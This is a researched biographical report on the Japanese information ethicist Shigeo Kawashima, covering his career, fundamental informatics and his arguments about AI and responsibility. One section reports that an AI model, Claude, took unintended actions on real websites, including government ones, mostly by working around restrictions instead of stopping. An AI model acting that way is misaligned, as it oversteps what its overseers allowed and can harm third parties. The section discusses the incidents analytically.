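# Shigeo Kawashima: career and path to AI ethics

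## Education, academic posts and present role

Shigeo Kawashima (河島茂生) is a Japanese scholar of media and information ethics and a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo. Information ethics is the study of how individuals should act and how societies should be organised where information technology shapes what people can do. Wedge's *The Generative AI Society* (生成AI社会, 2024), a publisher's flyer for one of Kawashima's books, lists current cases: chatbots that keep repeating discriminatory remarks, hiring systems that favour men, developers who take artists' work as training data without permission, political disinformation, and the electricity and water that AI consumes.

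The National Institute of Informatics (NII) runs KAKEN, Japan's public database of government research grants, which records researchers' affiliations and outputs by year. NII's KAKEN entry, *KAWASHIMA Shigeo*, lists Kawashima's research under library and information science and under humanistic and social informatics. The keywords are broader and include media theory, robots, cyborgs and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis, an unusual term in the profile of someone who writes about software, comes from a theory of living systems and refers to a system continually making its own components, as a living cell does. Kawashima's interest in systems goes back at least to the doctorate.

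### Keio, Tokyo and the doctoral thesis

Kawashima graduated from Keio University's Faculty of Policy Management, then completed the doctoral program at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies (学際情報学府) and received a doctorate in that subject. These details come from the author profile on the Wedge flyer, which gives no years.

The Tokyo school was still new, as the university had founded it in April 2000. The University of Tokyo's *Annual Report* (東京大学大学院情報学環・学際情報学府年報, 2005) sets out the plan behind it. A conventional Japanese graduate school keeps its teachers and students in one body, but here the students enrol in the Graduate School while the teachers belong to a twin organisation, the Interfaculty Initiative in Information Studies (情報学環). Half of the Initiative's 56 full-time academic positions were permanent, and the other half went to people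 on loan from elsewhere in the university for three to seven years.

The founders put engineers and humanities scholars together because they believed that information technology was changing behaviour, culture, industry and politics as well as machines, while research on information was scattered across disciplines, each with its own objects and methods. They wanted graduates who had a view across the sciences and humanities and real expertise somewhere between social informatics and computer science. One of the ten research areas was called "information, life and thought" (情報生命・思想).

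In April 2004 the school also merged with the university's Institute of Socio-Information and Communication Studies, which traced its history to a newspaper research room of 1929, and so gained a long tradition of media research. The courses listed on the *Research* page of the school's University of Tokyo website still range from socio-information and communication studies to applied computer science and biostatistics.

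Kawashima's thesis suited such a place. Japan's National Diet Library catalogues it under 2010, and its title translates as *A Systems-Theoretic Analysis of the Cohesiveness of Communication Groups on the Internet* (インターネット上のコミュニケーション集団の凝集性に関するシステム論的分析). Cohesiveness here means how strongly a group holds together. According to its subtitle, the 265-page thesis focuses on the limiting effect in chains of communication.

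The thesis draws partly on a survey that Kawashima and colleagues carried out in March 2006 on Pado Town (ぱどタウン), a Japanese community website. They posted a questionnaire on the site and received 9,831 valid responses. Some of the results appear in Kawashima (2011), *Characteristics of Communication on the Internet* (インターネット上のコミュニケーション特性), which refers readers to the thesis for the method. Seven in ten respondents had joined because a friend or acquaintance introduced them. On average, they had 5.90 acquaintances on the site whom they knew before using it and 17.19 whom they got to know afterwards, and 13.9% often or sometimes met in person someone they had first got to know there. Keener users were probably more likely to respond, so these figures may well overstate how sociable the average member was. Kawashima concluded that users built new networks on top of relationships they already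 had.

Judging from the same article, the "limiting effect" may be that the direction of a conversation narrows what participants are likely to write next, whatever they privately believe. Kawashima separates what people think from what they communicate. On 2channel (2ちゃんねる), a Japanese message board, users often posted hostile lines they did not mean because the conversation called for them. Kawashima applied the point to threats of crime as well. After a man killed passers-by in Tokyo's Akihabara district in June 2008, reports to the police of such threats online tripled, to about 2,800 by January 2009. In his account, some of the people who wrote them did not intend to hurt anyone and were going along with the mood of the site.

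Kawashima did not conclude that the internet inherently makes people behave this way. The article ends with the thought that media change along with the people who use them, and that the future of online communication depends on everyday choices.

One aside in it foreshadows Kawashima's later career. Kawashima mentions a definition of information as something that brings about value inside a living being, and credits it to two lecturers, one of them Yohei Nishida (西田洋平). Kawashima, who was receiving about 200 spam messages a day, remarks that spam contains no information if this definition is right. NII's list of outputs includes Nishida as a co-author in 2023 and a fellow speaker in 2024.

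Neither the National Diet Library's record nor the 2011 article includes the name of Kawashima's thesis supervisor. The Tokyo school gave each student a main supervisor and a deputy, so both names are missing. Kawashima later wrote and edited with Toru Nishigaki, the originator of fundamental informatics, a theory of information that starts from meaning for living beings instead of from data in machines. Their later collaboration is only weak evidence that Nishigaki supervised the thesis.

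### From the junior college to the professorship

The years just after the thesis are the hardest to document. Two publications connect Kawashima with Seigakuin University, which is separate from Aoyama Gakuin despite the similar name. The 2011 article appeared in Seigakuin's journal of library and information science, in a special issue tied to an endowed course on using information resources in the internet age. In 2015 the university library's bulletin published *Living Together with Computers* (コンピュータとの共生), a short essay in which Kawashima observed that computers could already write formulaic texts such as sports results and earnings reports.

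Kawashima may have taught a session of the endowed course, since the article reads like a written-up lecture and gives Nishida the title of lecturer. Teaching one session would be far less than a regular post. The article lists no affiliation for Kawashima, and universities often publish work by outsiders, so an appointment at Seigakuin remains unconfirmed.

Kawashima's career is better documented from 2017, though the information is spread across KAKEN, the publisher's flyer and two short institutional pages. *Shigeo, KAWASHIMA* is a page on CiNii, which, like KAKEN, is an NII database, and covers publications and authors. *KAWASHIMA Shigeo* is an English page from Kawashima's employer, Aoyama Gakuin University, and lists a job title, a department and one co-authored book, from January 2016.

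| Date in the source | Institution and unit | Rank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Aoyama Gakuin Women's Junior College, Department of Contemporary Liberal Arts (現代教養学科) | Associate professor | NII, KAKEN |
| 2021 | Aoyama Gakuin Women's Junior College, with the College of Community Studies as the unit | Associate professor | NII, KAKEN |
| 2022–2024 | Aoyama Gakuin University, College of Community Studies (コミュニティ人間科学部) | Associate professor | NII, KAKEN |
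| May 2024 | Aoyama Gakuin University, School of Cultural and Creative Studies (総合文化政策学部) | Associate professor | CiNii |
| October 2024 | Aoyama Gakuin University, School of Cultural and Creative Studies | Associate professor | Wedge |
| 2026 | Aoyama Gakuin University, School of Cultural and Creative Studies | Professor | NII, KAKEN |
| No date | Aoyama Gakuin University, School of Cultural and Creative Studies | Professor | Aoyama Gakuin University |

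The table starts in 2017 because the KAKEN database takes past affiliations from grant projects, and so records none for years in which a scholar has no grant. Kawashima's first grant in the database ran from 2017 to 2019, with the junior college as the host institution. Kawashima had therefore joined the college by 2017, but may have done so some time before.

KAKEN's entry for 2021 places the College of Community Studies inside the junior college, although the college is a faculty of the university and KAKEN lists it there from 2022. Perhaps somebody updated the unit's name but not the institution's, in which case Kawashima had already moved to the university in 2021. It is also conceivable that Kawashima had duties at both institutions during a handover and that the entry mixes the two. The date of the move is uncertain by one year at most, because the entries for 2020 and 2022 fit the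 junior college and the university respectively.

The sources also conflict for 2024. KAKEN lists Kawashima in Community Studies for that year, while CiNii lists the School of Cultural and Creative Studies as of May. The two databases are not fully independent, because CiNii draws partly on KAKEN, but CiNii dates its entry to a month and KAKEN gives only a span of years. The publisher's profile of October 2024 also lists the newer school, and an author has good reason to make sure a book's publicity gives the right job title. KAKEN's entry is probably the outdated one, since it depends on grant paperwork, which can easily lag behind a transfer.

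Kawashima appears to have changed schools by May 2024. April 2024 is a plausible date because the Japanese academic year begins in April, and a form completed before the move would still have listed the old affiliation. But if KAKEN's 2024 entry was out of date, its 2023 entry might have been too, so the move could have been earlier.

The October 2024 flyer lists Kawashima as an associate professor, and KAKEN's entry for 2026 gives the title of professor. KAKEN has no entry for 2025, and the university's own page lists Kawashima as a professor without a starting date. Promotions in Japan commonly take effect at the start of the academic year, so April 2025 and April 2026 are the most likely dates for this one, and these records give no reason to prefer either.

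### Other affiliations

Kawashima also has a position at Waseda University, another private university in Tokyo. In 2026, NII lists Kawashima as a visiting senior researcher at Waseda's robotics organization (次世代ロボット研究機構), with the additional title of visiting associate professor. That title is lower than Kawashima's full professorship at Aoyama Gakuin, perhaps because Waseda made the appointment before the promotion or ranks visitors on its own scale. Kawashima has been connected with Waseda since at least October 2024, when the publisher's profile described Kawashima as a researcher there.

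Kawashima has also worked as a researcher at RIKEN, Japan's large national institute for scientific research, and at the Institute for Information and Communications Policy (情報通信政策研究所), part of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, according to the profile. The profile lists these two affiliations and Waseda in one short, undated phrase that does not make clear whether they were current or past. Of the three, only Waseda appears among the current affiliations in KAKEN's entry for 2026. The other two may have ended by then, or may have been too minor or informal for a grant database to include.

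In October 2024, Kawashima was director of Aoyama Gakuin's institute on innovative technology and social co-creation (革新技術と社会共創研究所). Its name suggests that it aims to bring researchers and the wider society together. In 2023 it helped to organise a seminar series, "Information and Creativity" (情報と創造性), with a research group on neocybernetics and the fundamental informatics group of a Japanese society for information systems. Neocybernetics is a family of theories that describe systems from the standpoint of the observer or of the system itself. Kawashima gave the talk at the eleventh meeting, on the human creativity that supports the creativity of machines. It is unclear when Kawashima became director or whether Kawashima still held the post in 2026.

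Much of Kawashima's recent speaking has been outside academic conferences. NII records invited talks in 2022 and 2023 for a consortium on applied brain science, and one on the essence of AI ethics at the Tokyo University of Science's open college in December 2023. In 2025 Kawashima spoke at a training session for Tokyo's administrative scriveners (行政書士) about the future of their occupation in a society with generative AI. Administrative scriveners are licensed professionals who prepare documents for government offices.

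## From fundamental informatics to the ethics of AI

### One word for two things

Toru Nishigaki (西垣通) trained as an engineer and became a professor in the Interfaculty Initiative in Information Studies, whose staff taught at Kawashima's graduate school. In *The Range of Fundamental Informatics* (基礎情報学の射程), an article from 2012 or later, Nishigaki describes asking graduate students there what information is and how to measure it. Even very good students gave muddled answers. Nishigaki then asks whether it is contradictory to say that a thick book gave its reader little information.

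The confusion dates from the 1940s, when the American engineer Claude Shannon worked out how to measure the information sent over a communication line. He defined the information in a message by its improbability. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so one of eight equally likely messages carries three bits, whether it announces a lottery result or a cancer diagnosis. Shannon knew that the theory left out meaning, which engineers didn't need. The problem arose when other scholars borrowed the theory to describe people talking to each other, as if a speaker handed the listener a parcel of meaning to unwrap.

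Nishigaki's laboratory began building fundamental informatics in the early 2000s. In this theory, information is whatever produces meaning for a living being, and "meaning" is value for that being's life, which need not involve words. Nishigaki distinguishes three kinds of information. The change a novel makes in a reader's mind is life information (生命情報). If the reader puts the impression into words, the words are social information (社会情報). If the reader then emails them to a friend, computers handle the words as mechanical information (機械情報), by rules that don't depend on their meaning.

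The three kinds are nested, so all mechanical information is also social information and life information. Material on the internet still has meaning for the people who send and receive it, though not for the machines in between. Nishigaki calls it a complete misunderstanding to think that this material has no living meaning because machines carry it.

### Kawashima and Nishigaki

The earliest sign of a connection between Kawashima and Nishigaki is Kawashima's 2010 doctoral thesis. Nishigaki writes that fundamental informatics began in the Tokyo laboratory and lists the fields to which researchers had already applied it, citing the thesis for the study of web society. Kawashima was therefore probably working with Nishigaki's ideas by 2010, though the citation doesn't name a supervisor.

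They were certainly collaborating by September 2014, when University of Tokyo Press published *The Viability of Fundamental Informatics* (基礎情報学のヴァイアビリティ), a 234-page collection. The National Diet Library's record lists Nishigaki, Kawashima, Asaki Nishikawa and Nami Ohi as its editors. AI was only a small part of what this circle studied. Ohi had written a doctoral thesis on modern haiku, and Nishikawa had simulated groups of closed units that exchange views until one of them comes to dominate. Dominique Chen, a contributor to the book, wrote about using the theory to design information systems.

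Kawashima thus already had a theory of communication, centred on a distinction between two kinds of system, before turning to the ethics of AI.

### Cells, thermostats and spam filters

The distinction comes from the biologist Humberto Maturana and his student Francisco Varela, and is easiest to explain with a living cell. A cell takes in nutrients, and its enzymes turn them into new molecules. Some of these molecules are enzymes, which replace worn-out ones and keep the reactions going. Others become part of the membrane, which holds the enzymes close enough together to react. The reactions and the membrane depend on each other, and if either fails for long, the cell falls apart. Maturana and Varela called this process, in which a cell mainly makes itself, autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making".

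A thermostat, by contrast, warms a room but does not produce its own parts. A piece of metal bends as the temperature changes, and opens or closes a valve until the room reaches the target temperature. People made the metal part and chose the target.

Spam filters are a harder case because they change with experience. A filter picks out features from messages that people have labelled as spam and uses them to classify new messages. But it produces sorted mail, not the processor it runs on, and people decided that spam should be filtered. Thermostats and spam filters are both allopoietic machines, which produce something other than themselves for purposes set from outside.

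Nishigaki adds that a living system is "closed". The term refers to how a living thing responds, since a cell still needs food and energy from outside. Maturana arrived at the idea after shining light into pigeons' eyes and finding no clear match between the wavelength of the light and the pattern of activity in the retina. The pigeon's nervous system was responding in terms of its own past. Hashimoto (2011), in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, a study of how the theory developed in Japan, describes this as "informationally closed".

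Neocybernetics applies the same pattern to minds, in which thoughts lead to further thoughts, and to societies, in which communications lead to further communications. Maturana and Varela disagreed about extending it to societies. Varela wanted to keep "autopoiesis" for biology and call societies "autonomous systems", a broader term. Nishigaki thinks the disagreement was mainly about words, but he avoided it by building a separate model in which one closed system can sit above another.

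Nishigaki gives the example of a company meeting. Each employee is free to think anything, but the meeting takes up only remarks relevant to its topic, and the company may eventually push out someone who keeps missing the point. The employee works almost like a machine that produces relevant remarks when viewed from the company's position, but not from the employee's own. Whether a system looks autonomous therefore depends partly on the observer's position, which makes it harder to divide the world neatly into living beings and machines.

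### The argument of 2016

Kawashima (2016) applied the distinction to AI in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence* (ネオ・サイバネティクスの理論に依拠した人工知能の倫理的問題の基礎づけ), published in the refereed journal *Socio-Informatics*. The article's CiNii record lists Kawashima at Aoyama Gakuin Women's Junior College, so the appointment there began by 2016, a year before the affiliations in KAKEN start.

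The paper concerns the "third boom" in AI, the wave of machine learning then under way. Kawashima argues that this AI, unlike living beings, does not produce itself and has to give outputs that fit purposes set by people. It therefore does not meet the conditions for being held responsible. If nobody can sensibly blame the machine, ethical questions about AI are ultimately questions about human conduct.

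Kawashima expected people to resist this conclusion in practice, because they readily treat lifeless things as persons and grow especially fond of things modelled on living creatures. If enough people became strongly attached to AI, society would have to deal with that attachment. Even then, Kawashima held, AI would remain an allopoietic machine, different from both a human being and a juridical person (an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as a person).

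The mention of juridical persons is useful because companies are the obvious counterexample. Courts hold them liable even though they have no bodies or feelings. One possible reply is that neocybernetics describes an organisation as a closed system that keeps producing its own communications. On that description, a company is more like a cell than a thermostat, and one can hold it responsible without having to hold a chatbot responsible too.

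The step from "does not produce itself" to "cannot be responsible" is weaker. Bacteria produce themselves but are not held responsible for infections, so autopoiesis can be at most one of several conditions for responsibility, and the argument needs a reason for including it. Nishigaki offers one in a short undated essay, *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* is Japanese for heart or mind). He argues that living beings follow rules they have set for themselves, while machines act only as people have directed or programmed them. He concludes that it is impracticable to treat machines as having free will or to hold them responsible for a mistaken medical diagnosis.

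Kawashima gave a more down-to-earth reason in a 2017 conference paper, *Distinction and Intersection of Mental Dimension / Social Dimension*. The paper points out that people are heavily involved in deciding what an AI system is for, which learning method it uses, what hardware it runs on and what data it learns from. This argument is based on human control and doesn't depend on autopoiesis. It is also more vulnerable to changes in technology, because it weakens as people control less of what a system does.

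In the same paper, Kawashima rejects a misreading of the theory in which autopoiesis is good in itself. If people had to value all self-producing systems equally, they could not get rid of dangerous pests or eat even plants. The theory describes how living things differ from machines, but people still have to work out what they owe to each.

Kawashima also made the earlier conclusion more precise by separating the mind from society. AI had not entered the human mind, where thoughts still followed from thoughts. Medical implants such as cochlear implants did not change this, because they connect to the nervous system, which Kawashima counts as part of the mind's surroundings. But AI had already entered the communications that make up society. One of Kawashima's examples is a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans, such as DeShawn, were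 more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at an arrest record. In 2017 Kawashima still traced questions about AI back to people, but now considered whole social systems as well as individuals.

### What people and machines share

Anyone who insists that humans differ from machines has to admit how much the two have in common. *"Human Orientation" in an AI Society* (Kawashima, 2019) sets out their similarities and differences as a basis for judging codes of AI ethics. Kawashima's later book, *Ethics of Future Technology* (未来技術の倫理), contains the fullest version, which compares the two on seven points.

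Kawashima finds no difference on five of them, if one looks only at information and ignores what things are made of. People reason logically, and so do computers. A human body stays near 36 degrees whether the air is at zero or forty, and refrigerators and air conditioners also hold a temperature steady. Cells copy their DNA when they divide, much as computers back up data. A spam filter learns, if learning means taking in what a teacher says and then giving the right answer. Brains have neurons, and neural networks have a workable imitation of them. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that weighs its inputs and outputs a 0 or a 1.

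The sixth point of comparison is autonomy. Kawashima gives both humans and machines a triangle, a mark between yes and no, because the word means something different for each. Only the seventh point, autopoiesis, separates them completely. Humans have it, and Kawashima notes that no existing machine does.

Some pioneers of computing took the likenesses seriously. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built a device of four boxes that returned to balance when disturbed, and described it as alive. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat could be said to have beliefs. Kawashima answers that if learning is what makes us human, then spam filters, which also learn, would have to count as human too.

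Kawashima traces the slide to the problem that had troubled Nishigaki. Once scholars used "information" both for Shannon's signals and for what matters to a creature's survival, they could describe both people and computers as devices that take in, process and output information. That description leads easily to talk of uploading minds and forecasts of superintelligence. Kawashima cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire up to about 200 times a second, with processors, which run at about two billion cycles a second.

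But the comparison is little help in judging how capable AI can become, because a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task and still be allopoietic. Forecasts of superintelligence are about performance, which depends on inference and learning, and Kawashima accepts that machines can do both. Kawashima even concedes that, in processing alone, computers will eventually overtake the human brain.

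The comparison is a stronger argument against the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who draws a moral conclusion from the similarities. Floridi argues that ethics has unfairly favoured living things, and that everything that can be described as information has some moral value and belongs to a single "infosphere". Kawashima sees this as another case of one word covering too much, although Floridi accepts that computers cannot handle meaningful information.

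Nishigaki and Takenouchi (2009) had already raised a different objection in *The Informatic Turn*. The aim of Floridi's ethics is to reduce entropy, roughly disorder, in the infosphere, but they pointed out that entropy depends on who is measuring it, so one has to say who the observer is. In his commentary for the Japanese translation of Floridi's short book *Information*, Kawashima presented Floridi's theory and neocybernetics as different approaches to building an infosphere.

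### Agents that work around restrictions

The description of AI as giving outputs that fit people's purposes, natural in 2016, looks less secure ten years later. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

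The 2016 paper came out a decade before these incidents, so this report's answer to whether they refute Kawashima comes from analyzing the argument, not from Kawashima.

Kawashima wrote that allopoietic machines "must" give outputs in line with human purposes. This could be a prediction about behaviour, which the incidents contradict, or a description of what the machines are for, in which case the incidents are malfunctions. A malfunctioning machine is still a machine, just as a thermostat is when it sticks and overheats the house. The second reading fits the theory better, because Kawashima defines the two kinds of system by what they produce. Claude got past restrictions, but it did not make its own chips, electricity or training data.

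Nishigaki had considered a similar objection about programs that learn. These programs alter their own rules as they run, and even their designers may be unable to predict what they will do next. Nishigaki replies that people fixed both the starting rules and the rule for changing them. Anyone who has both, along with a full record of the inputs, can rerun the program's history and get the same outputs, which is roughly what programmers do when debugging. This is impossible with an animal. An owner can guess that a pet will eat its favourite food, but if it doesn't, the owner can only speculate about why.

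In principle, Claude would probably pass this test for being a machine. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the record would have to include the random draws as well as everything the websites sent back. Engineers could then replay an incident step by step.

Yet the test is weaker than it looks, because it sorts systems by whether an observer can get access to their rules. If scientists could one day record and replay everything in a worm's nervous system, the worm would fail the test for autonomy but be just as alive. Nishigaki would say they couldn't, because a living thing may always respond to a new stimulus in a new way, but that assumes the difference the test is supposed to show. Also, nobody wrote the rules that a trained model ends up with. Engineers wrote the training procedure, which produced the model's behaviour in a form they can copy perfectly but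 understand only in part.

Self-production is therefore the stronger basis for Kawashima's position. Agents that evade restrictions do not challenge it, but a system that obtained its own hardware and power, replaced its own parts and kept itself running without human help would.

Some thinkers close to neocybernetics would still draw the boundary elsewhere. The French psychoanalyst Félix Guattari held that machines that look allopoietic on their own can become autopoietic in combination with people, and the American media scholar Mark Hansen, who helped to name neocybernetics, built on this idea. Nishigaki finds Hansen's version too vague about how the layers of such a hybrid fit together. But Hansen's version does fit the 2026 incidents in one respect, because Claude was acting within an arrangement of staff, tests and websites that no single part controlled.

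The incidents are a bigger problem for Kawashima's other argument, which is based on control. People chose Claude's training and tasks, but not what it did on those websites. Nishigaki calls such systems "pseudo-autonomous" and still holds that nobody can hold them accountable for what they do. Anthropic's response was consistent with that view. The company investigated and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic was clearly the one that should act, because it had built the model and was also running it. When one company builds an agent, another deploys it and a third party is harmed, tracing responsibility back to people doesn't settle which people are responsible.

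## Autonomy and responsibility: the work of 2017 to 2021

### A grant on AI, robots and cyborgs

From 2017, Kawashima studied which people should be held responsible for harm caused by machines if the machines themselves can't be, largely with a government grant for young researchers. The project, *Theoretical and empirical research on ethical problems of artificial intelligence*, ran from April 2017 to March 2020 on a budget of ¥4.03 million, roughly US$36,000 at the time.

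In the final report on the grant, Kawashima says the project aimed to fill an "ethical vacuum" that new technology creates. The introduction to *Ethics of Future Technology*, the book that brought together the project's work, gives older examples. Kawashima points out that nobody needed to ask whether one person's organs should go to another until doctors had drugs to suppress the immune system, and that parents did not have to decide what to do about a prenatal diagnosis until doctors had ultrasound.

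Kawashima reported three main findings. People and machines differ in kind but seem to merge when one looks at society as a whole, and the merged system limits what individuals can do. Responsibility for AI should have personal, organisational and collective layers, which Kawashima says the public also wants. Cyborgs, which combine a living body with a machine, get less attention than AI or robots and are disliked more.

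The grant report lists seven books, four articles and five conference presentations. The books include a dictionary of media terms to which Kawashima contributed five entries. Only one of the articles, on collective responsibility, was peer-reviewed.

### Newspapers and postal surveys

Kawashima counted newspaper articles to trace how the Japanese public came to imagine AI. Earlier versions of the study appeared in 2016 and 2017, the later one as *Changes in the Discourse on AI and Robots in Newspaper Articles* (新聞記事に見る人工知能やロボットの言説の変化). In *Ethics of Future Technology*, Kawashima extended the count to June 2020 and added cyborgs.

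The study covers the *Yomiuri* and the *Asahi*, Japan's two largest newspapers, and the *Nikkei*, a business daily. Kawashima searched each paper's database separately for the Japanese words for "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "cyborg", and counted the articles by year. He left out regional pages because the databases began including them on different dates.

These newspapers hardly mentioned AI in the late 1950s and 1960s, the period that histories of AI usually describe as its first boom. *Astro Boy* (鉄腕アトム), a cartoon about a robot, had high television ratings in the 1960s, but reporters covered it mainly as animation. Articles on AI became common only in the mid-1980s, above all in the *Nikkei*, while the trade ministry was funding a national project to build a "fifth-generation" computer. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted a machine that could make many logical inferences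 in parallel. The ministry and the press promised a computer that would think like a person and have eyes, ears and a mouth.

Coverage of AI began to fall around 1989, stayed low until 2012, climbed steeply from 2014 and peaked in 2018. Kawashima connects the 1980s boom with Japan's prosperity. The later boom came in a weak economy, and Kawashima thinks daily use of phones and search engines had made AI easier to imagine. The *Nikkei* wrote much more about robots from 1982, when industrial robots were spreading, while robot coverage in the other two papers first peaked in 2005. None of the three papers ran more than 22 articles a year on cyborgs, and most of those were about fiction.

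The search term may partly explain the fall after 2018. Kawashima checked that adding the English phrase "artificial intelligence" made no difference, but mentions no such check for the abbreviation "AI", which Japanese newspapers often use. Once readers knew the abbreviation, reporters could drop the longer word, and the search might then miss their articles. Kawashima also estimated the 2020 figure by doubling the count for January to June, when the pandemic dominated the news.

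Kawashima presented the survey on self-driving cars at a conference in 2017 with Satoshi Kitamura (北村智) and Yasufumi Shibanai (柴内康文). It dealt with attitudes to the trolley problem, among other things. In the standard version, a runaway tram will kill five workers unless the driver diverts it to a track where it will kill one. For a self-driving car, the choice may be between saving its passenger and saving people in the road. The grant report gives only the title of the talk, with no sample size or results.

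Kawashima describes the project's two nationwide postal surveys, at least one of which probably supplied the data for the talk. An agency with a standing sample of individuals sent out and collected the questionnaires. Kawashima chose postal surveys because people who answer online surveys may not be typical. The report criticizes surveys with very low response rates but omits the response rates for these two. Without those rates or the wording of the questions, it is hard to know how much weight to give the finding that the public supports layered responsibility.

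People's stated views may also be a poor guide to what they will accept in practice. In *Demand and Social Dilemmas Created by Self-Driving Cars* (自動運転車が生み出す需要と社会的ジレンマ), Morita and Managi (2018) put a similar dilemma to Japanese consumers in a large online survey and found a gap between the values people held and the cars they would buy. Likewise, someone could favour collective responsibility in a questionnaire and still object to paying for it.

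### From the shop counter to the stock market

Kawashima holds that people and machines differ in kind and also that they merge in society, and reconciles the two claims by changing the observer's position, as Nishigaki did with the company meeting. *Ethics of Future Technology* gives the example of a convenience store where a new cashier takes over the till. Customers can still pay, as they could if a machine took over instead. The cashier and the machine do the same job of keeping payments going from the standpoint of the economy, but they still differ in kind from the cashier's own standpoint.

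A person is therefore autonomous when seen from one position and heteronomous, or directed from outside, when seen from another. *Autonomy in the Age of AI* (AI時代の「自律性」, 2019) is about this duality. During the project, Kawashima had found that scholars used "autonomy" in many senses without distinguishing them, and he held a series of research meetings that led to the book. Its central questions are how human autonomy differs from a machine's and how to understand the heteronomy in human life.

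Programs can also combine to produce something that none of them would produce alone. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by more than 9% within minutes. Kawashima describes how trading programs sold shares to protect their owners' money, which led other programs to sell too. Each program was an ordinary allopoietic machine, but the chain of sales sustained itself and moved faster than people could respond.

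Even the builders of such systems have limited control over them. A company can design its software as it likes, but nobody will use it if it doesn't work with everyone else's. Kawashima therefore sees developing technology as partly a collective act, which links the theory to the argument about responsibility.

### Electronic persons and collective responsibility

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider ways of dealing with the damage that robots cause, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A robot with that status would be an "electronic person", responsible for making good the damage it caused.

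In *Collective responsibility under AI network* (AIネットワーク状況下における集合的責任), Kawashima (2019) rejects the status of "electronic person" and defends collective responsibility, which a group or social system bears instead of one individual. Kawashima argues that the status would treat a machine as a person even though it does not produce itself, which misdescribes the machine and causes ethical problems. Kawashima also considers the status unnecessary, because a system of collective responsibility could compensate victims without it.

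Kawashima thinks the group should pay only when nobody can trace the harm to a particular party. Without this collective responsibility, victims would go uncompensated and people might avoid developing or using AI. If a person or company is clearly at fault, that party should answer for the harm. Otherwise developers and users might grow careless, criminals might escape blame, and companies would have less reason to improve their products.

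The 2010 crash is a good test, although Kawashima uses it to illustrate how programs interact, not to assign blame. The first step is to look for a culprit. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had tried to mislead other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. Under Kawashima's rule, Sarao is responsible for his own fraud.

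But Sarao's orders did not cause the whole fall. Much of it came from programs that were doing roughly what their owners intended, and Kawashima would hold the group responsible for that part. The stock exchanges did something similar in practice when they cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. This rescued people who had sold shares for almost nothing, but not those who had sold at half price. A fund paid for by every firm that trades by program could have covered those losses too, but somebody would have had to decide how much each firm owed. In the grant report, Kawashima listed the design of such institutions as work still to do.

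Naoe (2025) has since proposed spreading responsibility unevenly across networks of people and artefacts, partly according to each party's role. Under this proposal, a firm that sold heavily in the crash might bear more responsibility than one that sold little.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener disputes the premise that harm from AI can leave nobody responsible. He argues that too many parties are responsible. On this view, every firm whose program joined the selling in 2010 bears some responsibility, and the difficulty is dividing it up. Kiener's and Kawashima's views could lead to the same fund, but on Kiener's, firms would be paying for what they did, whereas on Kawashima's, they could be paying as members of a group, without being at fault.

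Existing product liability law can already make a manufacturer compensate the victims of a defective product. In *AI Networks and Product Liability* (AIネットワークと製造物責任), Hirano identifies a problem when the product relies on someone else's AI. The manufacturer may compensate the victim and then fail to recover the money from the AI supplier, because the system is too opaque to prove that the AI was at fault. The victim is no worse off, but the wrong company may bear the cost, which is a good practical argument for sharing that cost.

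The best case for electronic persons also begins with companies. The philosopher Christian List observes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, could bear responsibility themselves under certain conditions. Electronic personhood also has a practical attraction, because someone injured by a robot could claim against the robot's own insured assets without proving which of many programmers, suppliers and operators had made a mistake.

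Kawashima's objection that robots do not produce themselves has little force against the practical version, since legal personhood is a tool that the law can give to almost anything. New Zealand gave it to a river in 2017. The objection that electronic persons are unnecessary is much stronger. A robot has only the money people give it, so an electronic person with assets is in effect an insurance fund in the robot's name. If the assets ran out, the manufacturer could say the robot owed the rest and refuse to pay. Kawashima's worry about careless developers applies here too.

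More than 150 experts opposed the proposal in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never turned it into draft legislation. In October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the organisations that supply and use AI.

### Human intervention and fairness

Whereas collective responsibility deals with harm after it has happened, Kawashima's other main paper of 2019, on "human-centred" AI, is about who should make decisions in the first place. It examines a Japanese government panel's draft principles for using AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which ran the panel (the Conference toward AI Network Society), dates the draft to July 2018 and the final guidelines to August 2019 in its *Comparison Table of AI Guidelines* (AIガイドライン比較表).

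Kawashima focuses on the draft's principle of fairness, especially its provision for human intervention. He argues that when a decision seriously affects someone's life, a human must take ethical responsibility for it and not pass it on to a machine. His reason is that each person is a unique, self-producing being, and only another such being can properly answer for what happens to them. On this view, a company that uses software to reject job applicants could not blame the software for the rejections.

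Kawashima also wanted fairness to include protection against social exclusion. If an employer, a lender and a landlord all rely on similar data about the same person, each refusal might look reasonable, but together they could leave the person without work, credit or a home. Kawashima adds that exclusion also harms people who are not excluded, because it makes society less stable.

The panel's August 2019 *Detailed Explanation of the AI Utilization Principles* (AI利活用原則の各論点に対する詳説) also puts human judgment under another principle, "proper use", under which users should divide roles suitably between people and AI systems.

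In a later article on automated hiring, Hirano rejects critics' argument that people's preference for human decisions is a harmful bias when AI predicts more accurately. He warns of the opposite bias, trusting machines too much, and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly doubted a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack.

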